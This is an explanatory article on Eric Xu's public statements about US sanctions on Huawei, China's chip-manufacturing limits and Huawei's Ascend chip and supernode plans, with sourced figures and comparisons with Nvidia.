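# Eric Xu on US sanctions, chip manufacturing limits and China's AI compute

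## US sanctions and Huawei's goal of survival

Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun) is a deputy chairman of Huawei, the Chinese company that makes telecoms equipment, smartphones and AI chips. He is also one of the few deputies who take six-month turns as its rotating chairman. The United States has restricted what Huawei can buy since May 2019, and Xu has often spoken in public about how the company plans to operate under the restrictions. Across these statements, he argues that the sanctions will last, that China's chip manufacturing will lag as a result, and that Huawei must therefore get its AI computing power by joining many weaker chips into one machine. His view that the sanctions will last is the oldest part of this argument and has hardly changed in seven years.

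Xu joined Huawei in August 1993, just after finishing his doctorate, when the company had 600 employees and was developing digital telephone switches. He took over its wireless business in 2003 and the committee that reviews all its product investments in 2005. He described his career in an essay for *TIME* in November 2026, which the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) translated in *华为轮值董事长罕见在美国《时代》杂志刊文* (2026). He also wrote that Huawei's research arm, the 2012 Laboratories, began work on AI in 2016, three years before the sanctions.

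Huawei created the post of rotating chairman in March 2018, and Xu was the first to hold it, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Rings Up Top-Level Management Changes* (2018). Each holder heads the board for six months and is the company's "foremost leader" during that time, in the words of Huawei's *Executives* page. In practice, power is shared. Soon after the change, TechCentral, a South African technology site, counted three leaders at any one time: the founder and chief executive Ren Zhengfei, the chairman Liang Hua, and the deputy chairman serving as rotating chairman. Deputies also keep the title of rotating chairman between turns, which causes confusion in press reports. Xu's present turn began on 1 October 2026 and runs to the end of March 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Xu appointed as Huawei's rotating chairman*.

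### Getting used to the Entity List

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei and its chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, to the Entity List. Nobody may send US-origin goods or technology to organisations on this list without a licence. The US government believes that the Chinese government uses Huawei's equipment for spying. Google soon announced that it would stop providing some Android services for Huawei phones, and the contract manufacturer Flex cut its production for Huawei. But US chip suppliers, which earned a great deal from Huawei, lobbied against the ban, and four days after the listing the department granted the first of a series of 90-day reprieves.

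On 23 August 2019, Xu launched the Ascend 910, a chip for training AI models, and was asked whether the restrictions would hold back its development. *Huawei Launches New A.I. Chip As Company Enters ‘Battle Mode’ To Survive* (Barrett, 2019) reported that he answered, "We've already become used to living and working with entity list restrictions." He thought relief was unlikely and expected more work and lower efficiency, but nothing insurmountable. Two US companies, Synopsys and Cadence, could no longer work with HiSilicon, which used their software to design chips, but Xu said "there will always be alternative companies". Ren sounded much less calm. In a memo that week, he told staff that Huawei faced a "live or die moment", and he discounted the 23% rise in first-half revenue, which he attributed partly to Chinese customers paying on time out of sympathy.

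Xu had some reason to be calm, because Huawei had lost American suppliers but could still get its chips made. HiSilicon designs chips but owns no factory, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. In 2019 its foundry was TSMC in Taiwan. Foundries compete on process nodes, which are successive generations of manufacturing technology named in nanometres. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy per operation. TSMC's technology was at or near the most advanced in the industry, and the Entity List did not by itself stop TSMC from working for Huawei, because a chip made in Taiwan did not usually count as a US good.

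Xu was acting chairman when he presented Huawei's 2019 results in March 2020. His term ran from October 2019 to the end of March 2020, according to Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chairman Tenure* (2019). The year looked good for a company under embargo. Sales had risen 19.1% to $123 billion and net profit 5.6% to $9 billion, though this was the slowest profit growth in three years. Xu expected 2020 to be the hardest year yet. He warned Washington that more restrictions could open a "Pandora's box" and that Beijing would not "sit there and watch Huawei being slaughtered" (quoted in Paul, *Huawei Chief Warns US of Tough Response to Supply Restrictions*).

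This was a poor forecast of the next few months. Washington went further within two months, and China at first responded only with words. Its commerce ministry had threatened a year earlier to draw up a blacklist of US companies but had not done so. Now the Global Times, a state-run tabloid, named Qualcomm, Apple, Cisco and Boeing as possible targets.

### The loss of TSMC

On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department changed the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods that foreign companies make with US technology. The new version required a foundry anywhere in the world to get a US licence to make chips to a Huawei design if it used US tools or software, which every advanced foundry needed. TSMC, whose second-largest customer was Huawei, stopped taking new orders from Huawei, according to a Nikkei report cited in Fortune's *Huawei says “survival” is primary focus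 as U.S. expands restrictions*. The department allowed 120 days for existing orders, so deliveries could continue until mid-September.

Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. On 17 August 2020 the department extended the licence requirement to any chip that depended on US technology, whoever had designed it, if Huawei was a party to the deal. From that autumn Huawei needed US government approval to have TSMC make the advanced chips it had designed or to buy comparable ones elsewhere.

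The best-known line about survival came from Guo Ping, another rotating chairman, who told Huawei's annual analyst summit three days after the May announcement that "Survival is the key word for us at present". He also said, according to IT Business, that a year on the Entity List had required more than 15,000 person-years of work, 16 million lines of rewritten code, over 1,800 redeveloped circuit boards and larger stocks of parts. Nearly all of that effort went into redesigning Huawei's products to work without American components and software, which did nothing to replace a foundry.

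Eleven months later, at the analyst summit in April 2021, Xu told journalists, "Our goal for this year is still to survive," according to RCR Wireless News. He added that Huawei now had more confidence and hoped to find time to think about living "a bit better". Joe Biden had replaced Donald Trump as president in January, but Xu did not expect the change to help Huawei. He said the company had to plan on the assumption that it would stay on the list for a long time. Chen's *Huawei under no ‘illusion’ about US lifting sanctions* quotes him on the danger of basing plans on fantasy: "we will be dead by doing that".

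Huawei based the rest of its plan on that assumption. It had enough chips in stock for its business customers, but they would eventually run out. It would put more money into businesses that depend less on advanced process nodes, such as software for self-driving cars, in which it planned to invest over $1 billion that year, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. It would also keep HiSilicon, its chip design team, for as long as it could, though no manufacturer would make its chips. HiSilicon could earn nothing without one, so Huawei was betting that a foundry would become available.

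Xu expected somebody to invest in supplying chips to Chinese companies within the US rules because demand was so large. China bought about $400 billion worth of chips a year, and Huawei had been the world's third-largest buyer after Apple and Samsung. Other Chinese companies feared they would be sanctioned next and had been stockpiling three to six months' supply, which Xu blamed for part of the global chip shortage. Huawei needed its own stock to last until the new supply arrived, and Xu hoped its "global partners" would make the investment. Demand did lead to new supply, as he had predicted, but the manufacturing came from inside China.

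The damage appeared in Huawei's accounts with a delay. In 2020, revenue still grew by 3.8% to 891.4 billion yuan, and net profit rose 3.2% to 64.6 billion. TSMC had delivered chips until September, and Huawei had stocks of them. Business was weaker abroad, where smartphone sales in the first quarter fell 35% from a year earlier, and China's share of total revenue rose from 59% to 65%. In 2021, revenue fell 28.6% to 636.8 billion yuan, according to Huawei's annual report, and sales in the consumer business, which includes phones, fell by about half. Part of the drop reflects the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, in November 2020, but Huawei sold Honor because it could no longer supply it with chips.

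Xu, again acting chairman according to Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chairman Tenure*, declared the emergency over in his New Year message to staff for 2023. "In 2022, we successfully pulled ourselves out of crisis mode," he wrote, according to The Wire China, and "U.S. restrictions are our new normal". Analysts had predicted a death spiral in 2020. Huawei had survived, but it was a smaller and different company and still had no source of advanced phone chips. Richard Yu, who chairs its consumer business, told foreign reporters in September 2026 that Huawei only resumed making smartphone chips in China in 2023, according to the technology site ITHome's *余承东称华为自2019年以来为生存克服了许多困难，基本摆脱美国技术依赖* (2026). On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro and returned to 5G phones, which CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* treats as a landmark for export controls. Huawei's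 backing of HiSilicon had succeeded about three years after TSMC's last deliveries.

### Thanking the United States

By 2026 Xu had moved from talking about enduring US pressure to expressing something like gratitude for it. Asked how Huawei had come up with LogicFolding, a chip architecture it had just unveiled, he said the company could not have done it without the United States "forcing our country, our company, and our industry". He also thanked the United States for letting China's chip industry "truly grow". The quotations are from TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government*, which credits a Chinese post on Weixin, the Chinese version of WeChat.

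The English wording of Xu's remark is second-hand and varies between reports. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*, which relies on another site, Huawei Central, has Xu say that Huawei "wouldn't have done" it. TechRadar has "wouldn't have been able to", which changes the point from motive to ability. Xu was not leading the company when the remarks appeared, as David Wang was rotating chair from April to September 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Huawei names David Wang as rotating chair succeeding Sabrina Meng*. He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, had expressed a similar sentiment a few days earlier, telling the People's Daily that the restrictions were very harsh but had also given her staff "a purer motivation to work" (SMM, 2026).

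It is unclear how far the sanctions caused China's chip industry to grow, since much of what Xu gave thanks for predates them. Masashi Umehara, in RUSI's *Huawei's ‘Spare Tyre 2.0’ and the Limits of US Sanctions*, dates Huawei's policy of preparing replacements for foreign parts, its "spare tyres", to the early 2000s, after a plan to sell the company to Motorola fell through in 2003. Huawei founded HiSilicon in 2004. Beijing's industrial plan Made in China 2025, with semiconductors at its core, was already some years old when the Commerce Department acted. In a letter to staff in May 2019, He Tingbo wrote that Huawei had long kept the spare tyres in reserve and that they had become the main ones overnight.

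Revenue in China's chip industry also did not grow faster after Huawei lost access to TSMC. *中国芯片一年卖了2400亿美元，但份额只有6%？* (2026), by the Chinese research group TOP创新区研究院, reports revenue of under $50 billion in 2013, $128 billion in 2020 and $240 billion in 2025. That is growth of more than 14% a year before 2020 and about 13% a year after it. These totals are a rough measure because they combine design, manufacturing and packaging.

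Chinese chip factories did buy more of their equipment from Chinese makers, 35% in 2025 compared with about a tenth three years earlier, by the same group's figures. Xu's claim is much stronger here, and the mechanism is plausible. A new domestic supplier needs customers who will put up with its early, worse products, and a customer who can buy the best foreign tool has little reason to. In *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, Peking University's Lu Feng wanted Beijing to get Chinese chip firms to buy from and sell to one another, and expected US controls to make those decisions easier. Even so, Washington shares the credit with Beijing, which has ordered Chinese companies to buy domestic AI chips and told customs officers to stop Nvidia's H200 at the border, according to Tom's Hardware.

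I would therefore read the thanks narrowly.

The sanctions probably sped up Huawei's switch to Chinese suppliers, but the company went about three years without new advanced phone chips of its own and lost more than a quarter of its revenue in 2021. Tom's Hardware is sympathetic to Xu's view but estimates that the chip bans delayed Chinese AI by a few years. Xu also has an interest in saying that the sanctions help Huawei, since the US government might drop them if it believed him. American critics of the controls, including the think tank ITIF, make a similar case. ITIF's *Huawei Chairman Thanks US Sanctions for Fueling China’s Chip Breakthroughs* (2026) refers back to the think tank's October 2025 report making this argument.

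### Self-sufficiency, even with worse chips

Xu gave a plainer justification on 17 September 2026, when he took questions during Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai. According to a transcript published by the news outlet Jiemian (界面新闻), *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*, he said that making its own chips was the only possible road for China. He argued that a country with 1.4 billion people and a vast industry, where all life and work involves chips, cannot let others sell it a chip one day and refuse the next. He conceded that Chinese chips might be somewhat worse and less advanced, but said the country would at least have them and could stop worrying every day about supply. He was sure that China would become fully self-sufficient in chips, but gave no date.

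This argument doesn't depend on the sanctions having helped anybody. It would apply even if they were lifted, because a supplier that has cut a customer off once can do it again. Recent US policy on AI chips fits Xu's description fairly well. Washington barred Nvidia's best chips from China in 2022, later barred the weaker versions Nvidia had made to comply, and then allowed the H200 under licence for a 25% fee. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. Data centres in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence before they give companies headquartered in China remote access to advanced AI chips, according to a pro-Huawei commentary, 华商韬略's *疯了！美国又猛推华为一把* (2026). Xu's 2019 assumption that relief was unlikely has held under three presidencies.

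Xu does not present self-sufficiency as an ideal. When a journalist at the same session asked what he hoped for from the coming meeting between the Chinese and US leaders, he said that all Chinese companies wished to compete in the market without government interference. He also regretted that globalisation was receding, according to a second transcript of the session, 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). The wish for no government interference is in tension with Beijing's orders to buy Chinese chips, from which Huawei benefits.

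Huawei has already carried out much of the policy in consumer devices. Xu told a Huawei software conference in August 2026 that the company had taken first place in China's market while its new products used only domestic chips and its own operating system, and he compared this to changing an aircraft's engine in flight. Most phone buyers can accept a slightly slower processor. A worse chip is a bigger disadvantage in AI, where customers want as much computing power as possible. Xu acknowledged in September that China's manufacturing processes still limit Huawei's individual chips and that the company cannot make enough of them.

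## Chip manufacturing limits: how good and how many

Xu explained the manufacturing problem at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference, on 19 September 2024. He said that US restrictions on AI chips were unlikely to end soon and that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time", according to the English text republished by Energy Monitor. He argued that China therefore had to plan on the nodes that were "practically available". Computing power that depended on more advanced nodes would not be "sustainable", in his view, because somebody else could cut off the supply.

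The following September, in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), he reduced the speech to five points:

1. AI needs a sustainable supply of computing power.
2. Mainland China will lag in process nodes for a relatively long time.
3. Only the nodes that China can actually get will give it a sustainable supply.
4. AI has become the main source of demand for computing power, which is changing how engineers build computing systems.
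5. Huawei will design a new architecture and build supernodes (many AI chips linked so closely that they work as one computer) and clusters of supernodes.

In the Chinese version of the 2024 speech, as translated in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Rotating Chairman Xu Zhijun*, Xu says China's chip manufacturing processes will stay behind "due to these sanctions". The English version mentions both the sanctions and the lag but doesn't say that one causes the other.

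Xu repeated the point in September 2026 and added that Huawei had no problem designing a single chip, according to Huxiu's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026). This explanation is convenient for him because it puts the fault with the factories rather than Huawei's designers, but the outside evidence mostly supports it.

### How an older node weakens an AI chip

Most of an AI chip consists of small circuits that multiply and add numbers. An older manufacturing process fits fewer of them in the same area. The designer can't make up for this just by enlarging the chip, because the lithography machine that prints the circuit pattern onto silicon with light can expose only about 850 mm² at a time. Chips made with an older process also use more energy per calculation, so a data centre with a fixed power supply can do less computing.

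The third problem is yield, the share of chips that work. The most advanced factories print their finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Chinese factories cannot buy EUV machines, so they use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) at 193 nm. One DUV exposure can print lines roughly 80 nm apart. To print finer lines, the factory must pattern a layer in several rounds, and each round takes time and can add defects or be slightly misaligned with the previous one.

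Defects ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. In the simplest model, the yield (the share of chips that work) is *Y* = e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the chip's area. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 70% of 120 mm² phone chips would work, 30% of 400 mm² dies and 14% of 665 mm² dies. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and a finished AI chip may contain several.) Real yields are somewhat better because manufacturers can switch off a faulty section and sell the rest.

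China's most advanced chipmaking process is N+3, from the Shanghai foundry SMIC. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in the Kirin 9030, Huawei's flagship phone chip of late 2025, and described it as a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm-class technology, made without EUV. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, took apart the Pro version of the same chip and compared it with a chip made on N6, a TSMC process that entered mass production in 2020. According to Notebookcheck, SemiAnalysis estimated that N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre and N6 about 108 million. By density alone, SMIC was about five years behind TSMC. It is further behind on energy efficiency. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reported that the chip was still significantly less efficient than those of its global peers.

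A process that works for phone chips may not work for AI chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) argued that N+3 was not viable for data-centre AI chips because the process was new and DUV has limits, so yields on such large dies would be low.

Huawei's Ascend AI chips appear to use older versions of SMIC's technology. According to Tom's Hardware, analysts believe SMIC made the Ascend 910B on N+1, its first 7nm-class process. The 910B's compute die, at 665 mm², is much larger than the TSMC-made die in the original Ascend 910, possibly because SMIC's transistors took up more room. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, joins two dies of about the same size as the 910B's. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of only about 400 mm². Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies,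 since Huawei expected to rely much more on SMIC for the 950. Xu named neither the foundry nor the node when he presented the 950.

### The Ascend roadmap

In the 2025 keynote, Xu announced a three-year plan for Ascend, with a new generation each year that doubles the computing power of the last. The table gives his dates and compute figures. The memory and link bandwidth figures for the later chips come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second. FP8 and FP4 are number formats of 8 and 4 bits, and halving the number of bits usually lets a chip do twice as many operations per second. Link bandwidth is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips.

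| Chip | Date planned in September 2025 | FP8 / FP4 compute | Memory and its bandwidth | Link bandwidth | Position by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 / 2 PFLOPS | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s | 2 TB/s | On sale in modest volume, with less memory |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 / 2 PFLOPS | 144 GB, 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s | Supernodes in testing; volume supply at the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
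| 960 | Q4 2027 | 2 / 4 PFLOPS | 288 GB, 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s | 960DT moved to Q1 2027, 960PR to Q3 2027 |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 4 / 8 PFLOPS | 288 GB, 14.4 TB/s | 4 TB/s | Still 2028, with a 980 added for 2029 |

The 950PR and 950DT share the same compute die but have different memory. A language model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer piece by piece, fetching data from memory for every piece. The PR has cheaper, slower memory and is meant for processing prompts and for recommendation systems. The DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth and is meant for generating answers and for training models.

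Some of the apparent progress from the 910C to the 950 comes from the number format. Xu gave 300 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision for a supernode of 384 910Cs, or about 0.78 PFLOPS per chip. If the 950 runs 16-bit numbers at half its FP8 rate, as is usual, it would reach about 0.5 PFLOPS, less than the chip it replaces. A drop would be expected, because the 950 has much less silicon on a similar node. Customers who can use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers still get a faster chip.

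Xu's comparison with Nvidia also shows how weak Huawei's individual chips are. He said that Huawei's supernode of 8,192 950DTs would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's NVL144 system and 6.7 times the computing power. Each Nvidia processor therefore has about 8.5 times the computing power of a 950DT. This count treats each Nvidia die as a processor, but Nvidia sells the dies in pairs, so each finished Nvidia product has about 17 times the computing power of a 950DT.

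On 17 September 2026, David Wang, then rotating chairman, announced new dates for the 960, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT is now due three quarters earlier and the 960PR one quarter earlier. Huawei does not seem to have cut the compute target to meet these dates. Its publicity text, in 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), gives 8 EFLOPS (8,000 PFLOPS) in FP8 for a supernode of 4,096 chips, which is still about 2 PFLOPS each. But Huawei only promises that the chips will be "ready" (就绪) by those dates. A finished design doesn't add factory capacity, and the 950DT will only just have reached volume supply when the 960DT is due.

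Huawei has made conflicting statements about the 950. The same text says that 950 supernodes are already in commercial use at scale. But according to Jiemian's transcript, Xu said on the same occasion that 950DT supernodes were still in testing and that not many 950PRs had reached the market. His account is more believable because it is less flattering to Huawei.

### Tau scaling and LogicFolding

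In May 2026 He Tingbo, Huawei's chip chief, proposed another way around the node limit. Chipmakers have traditionally improved chips by shrinking transistors. Under her "Tau scaling law", they would instead shorten the time signals take to travel, written as τ (tau). The delay along a plain wire depends on its resistance multiplied by its capacitance. Both grow with length, so a wire twice as long has about four times the delay. Designers can therefore speed up a chip and save energy by placing its parts closer together.

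LogicFolding cuts a flat chip into two layers and stacks them, so that short vertical connections replace long horizontal wires. Huawei said that the autumn's Kirin phone chips would be the first to use it, and that by 2031 its high-end chips would have a transistor density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. It also said that it had designed and mass-produced 381 chips using the Tau principle over six years, which makes the principle very broad. TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* found little new in the principle and pointed to problems with cost, heat and design software.

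The first LogicFolding chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in the Mate 90 phones launched on 1 October. Huawei claims a 55% gain in transistor density on the same node. It also claims that, at equal performance, power use fell by 66% in the AI processor, 58% in the graphics processor and 41% in the main processor's performance cores (Li, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, 2026). Liao Heng, HiSilicon's chief scientist, had said in the summer that the world would understand the approach once research firms took the chip apart (China Daily, *Western chip giants could hit their limits*, 2026).

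The first teardown confirmed that the chip is stacked, but Huawei may not have folded much logic. Kurnal Insights, a chip analysis firm, photographed two stacked dies of about 121 mm² each, one for logic and one for cache, the fast memory close to the processor. An analyst who studied the photographs thought that SMIC had made the logic die on N+3 and the cache die on the older N+2, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, also doubted how much logic was folded, since the lower die is mostly cache and input-output circuits. Stacking cache is not new, as AMD has sold processors with extra cache stacked on them since 2022. However, Qualcomm's reported interest in the patents suggests that the design has some value, and the research firm Bernstein called it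 an underrated breakthrough that cut Apple's lead in phone chips from about four years to three.

He's paper gives the new chip an "equivalent" density of about 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro. (SemiAnalysis must have counted differently to get 113 million for N+3.) If "equivalent" means that she counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one, the chip has about 119 million transistors per square millimetre of silicon that SMIC has to make. The new chip uses about twice as much silicon as the one before it. Stacking can make a better chip on an old node, and it lets Huawei put part of the design on an older production line, but it does not relieve a shortage of factory capacity.

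No Ascend chip uses LogicFolding yet. Huawei says that the 970 and 980 will follow the Tau approach in 2028 and 2029. Heat will be a much harder problem for Ascend chips than for phone chips. The first 950PR card draws 600 watts, compared with a few watts for a phone chip, and Bernstein already lists heat as a challenge for stacked chips in mass production.

### Too few chips

In September 2026, Xu admitted that Huawei can't make enough AI computing equipment even for China, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026). Xu said in Jiemian's transcript that the company supplied whatever it could make, and he wanted its suppliers to expand faster. Chinese customers came first, and only a few other countries got any chips, in very small numbers.

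Huawei does not publish its Ascend output, but its supernode counts give a rough idea. Xu said in September 2025 that Huawei had deployed more than 300 910C supernodes, and a year later the total had passed 1,000. At up to 384 chips each, that is about 115,000 chips by the first date and 384,000 by the second, not counting chips sold in other forms. The best-known outside estimate, which was lower than many expected at the time, came from Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls. He told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending the controls, so he had a reason to make Huawei's output look small, but his figure is consistent with the supernode counts.

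Liao expects China to have six or seven frontier AI labs within two years, and he thinks each will need a system of around 200,000 chips to train its models. Training at these labs alone would take 1.2 to 1.4 million chips, three to four times as many as Huawei had put into 910C supernodes by September.

Even the 384,000 figure is weak evidence of what China can manufacture. A teardown of the 910C found dies made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Notebookcheck. Huawei reportedly used a shell company to get TSMC dies for nearly three million Ascend chips, years after TSMC had stopped taking its orders. If the three million refers to dies rather than finished chips, they would be enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs, still more than all the supernodes needed. When Xu told his audience in 2024 to plan on process nodes that were practically available,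 Huawei had a large stock of chips made on a node that was officially unavailable to it. The 950 will be a much better test of SMIC's capacity.

Memory may be an even tighter limit. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Xu announced two kinds of Huawei HBM for the 950 but did not say who would make them. In late November 2026, no Chinese manufacturer was producing HBM in volume and Huawei had still not named its source, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026).

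The shortage is already raising prices. Huawei raised the indicated price of a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20% to 50% higher than two months earlier, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Its Chinese rivals Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases. TrendForce also reported that the first 950PR card had 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth, instead of the planned 128 GB and 1.6 TB/s. Both figures are exactly one-eighth lower, which would fit Huawei leaving out or switching off one-eighth of the memory. That would let it use faulty memory, though it could also just be a way to make a cheaper model.

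When a journalist asked Xu which steps were holding back Ascend production, he did not name any. He said that China's bottlenecks were basically the same as the world's, because nobody had prepared for such a surge in demand for AI. That comparison is only partly convincing. Memory is scarce everywhere, but Nvidia can buy HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix and have its chips made at TSMC, and Huawei can openly do neither. Xu expected global supply to match demand in about 2029, with prices possibly staying high until then. He expected China to take somewhat longer but gave no date. Until supply catches up, Huawei's supernodes will have to compete for the same scarce chips, and each supernode needs a lot of them because the individual chips are weak.

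## How supernodes are meant to make up for weaker chips

Xu's case for supernodes comes down to a multiplication:

useful compute = number of chips × peak compute per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that a real workload achieves. For model training, engineers call it MFU (model FLOPS utilisation). The limits of China's factories lower each chip's peak, so Huawei uses more chips. But utilisation tends to fall as a system grows and its chips spend more time waiting for one another. Supernodes are meant to prevent this fall. In September 2026 Xu said that Huawei led the world in joining many chips into one computer, according to the transcript in 母 (2026), *华为开创AI时代计算架构*.

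### Why chips wait for one another

The largest AI models don't fit on one chip, so engineers divide the work among many chips, which proceed in steps. In each step, the chips calculate with the data in their own memory, exchange results, and wait at a barrier until the last one has finished. A step takes as long as the slowest chip's calculation, plus the time to move the data and the time for the barrier, so one slow chip or link delays all the others. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced this model of parallel computing in 1990, and HiSilicon's chief scientist builds on it in a paper on Huawei's architecture, Liao (2026), *Many Processors, Still One Computer*.

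How often the chips have to wait depends on how engineers divide the work. Chips that share a single matrix multiplication must combine their results many times in every layer. Many models also contain sub-networks called "experts", only a few of which process each token (a word or part of a word). Chips that hold different experts all exchange bursts of data with one another. Chips that train separate copies of the model on different examples need to combine results only once per training step, so they can be in different halls with slower links between them.

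In a conventional cluster, the fastest links only connect chips within the same server or cabinet. This limits how many chips can share work that requires them to exchange data frequently. A supernode extends the fast links across many cabinets.

### UnifiedBus

Huawei's protocol for these links is UnifiedBus, or Lingqu in Chinese. Nvidia uses NVLink within a cabinet and usually InfiniBand between cabinets. Liao told journalists that converting data between those two protocols takes at least a microsecond, whereas UnifiedBus can pass data from the inner network to the outer one in about 150 nanoseconds because both networks use the same protocol.

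UnifiedBus also lets a chip read and write another chip's memory with the same kind of instructions it uses for its own. In older networks, a chip sends a message and software at the other end has to handle it. Any processor on the bus can start a transfer, so requests don't queue at a central processor.

Xu said in his 2025 keynote that copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, and that ordinary optical links reach further but fail too often. Huawei's optical links can span more than 200 metres, and detect a fault and switch paths within about 100 nanoseconds. Xu gave the delay between chips in different cabinets as 2.1 microseconds, compared with about 3 for the best existing technology. Liao gives a much lower figure, around 100 nanoseconds for a round trip. Light in a glass fibre travels only about 20 metres in that time, so his figure can apply only to chips that are close together.

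Xu has explained the origins of UnifiedBus in two ways. In 2025 he said that research began in 2019 and that Huawei had focused on combining chips because it couldn't get advanced process nodes. In 2026 he stressed that the research had started before the sanctions, and predicted that the whole industry would take the same route. Huawei didn't lose TSMC as a supplier until 2020, so it may well have started work on supernodes as a bet on the future of AI and come to need them only later.

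### Supernodes on paper and on sale

The plans come from Xu's 2025 keynote. The later figures come from Huawei's product page for the Atlas 950 and its 2026 publicity text.

| System | Chips | Peak compute | Cabinets and floor space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 A3, delivered since March 2025 | 384 Ascend 910C | 300 PFLOPS (16-bit) | 16 cabinets |
| Atlas 950, 2025 plan | 8,192 Ascend 950DT | 8 EFLOPS (FP8) | 160 cabinets, 1,000 m² |
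| Atlas 950, product page | 1,024 Ascend 950DT | up to 1 EFLOPS (FP8) | 16 compute cabinets |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster, 2025 plan | 524,288 Ascend 950DT | 524 EFLOPS (FP8) | 10,240 cabinets |
| Atlas 960, 2025 plan | 15,488 Ascend 960 | 30 EFLOPS (FP8) | 220 cabinets, 2,200 m² |
| Ascend 960 supernode, as shown in 2026 | 4,096 Ascend 960 | 8 EFLOPS (FP8) | not stated |

The SuperCluster consists of 64 full-size Atlas 950 supernodes. Xu said it would go on sale in the fourth quarter of 2026 and would have 1.3 times the computing power of xAI's Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster.

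Both newer supernodes have shrunk since Xu announced them. The first real Atlas 950, which Huawei exhibited in July 2026, had 1,024 chips, according to 钛媒体's *昇腾950超节点真机首展，专为万亿级大模型训练与高并发推理设计* (2026). Huawei planned to show another of the same size in October, although ChinaTechNews's *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) still gave 8,192 as the maximum. Huawei's product page offers only 64 or 1,024 chips and lists 96 GB of memory per chip, a third less than the 144 GB Xu had announced. The 960 supernode has about a quarter of the chips planned. Xu said in September that the 960's specifications were the same as a year earlier, which is true of the chip's computing power but not of the supernode.

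Xu said the full-size Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, but the smaller version that Huawei lists for sale has about a fifth less than the NVL144. His figures imply that an NVL144 delivers about 1.2 EFLOPS in FP8 (the full-size Atlas 950's 8 EFLOPS divided by 6.7). The smaller version's sixteen cabinets of 950DTs deliver 0.94 EFLOPS, based on the product page's figure of 58.8 PFLOPS per cabinet.

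The gap between individual chips also seems to be growing. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) put the previous-generation 910C at about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. By Xu's NVL144 figures, it takes 17 of Huawei's 950DTs to match one packaged Nvidia GPU. His figures are for FP8 and the earlier comparison is for 16-bit numbers, but a change from three chips to 17 is too large for the number format alone to explain. If Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, each new supernode will need more chips to keep up.

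Huawei's links compare much better with Nvidia's than its chips do. Xu claimed 62 times the NVL144's total link bandwidth for 56.8 times as many processors, so each Ascend chip has slightly more bandwidth than an Nvidia die. Relative to computing power, Huawei has about nine times as much bandwidth (62 divided by 6.7). It needs some of the extra because dividing work among more chips creates more traffic. If engineers split a matrix multiplication into eight smaller ones, each has an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data to move, so the traffic per calculation doubles. On paper, nine times the bandwidth is much more than Huawei needs to handle roughly twice the traffic.

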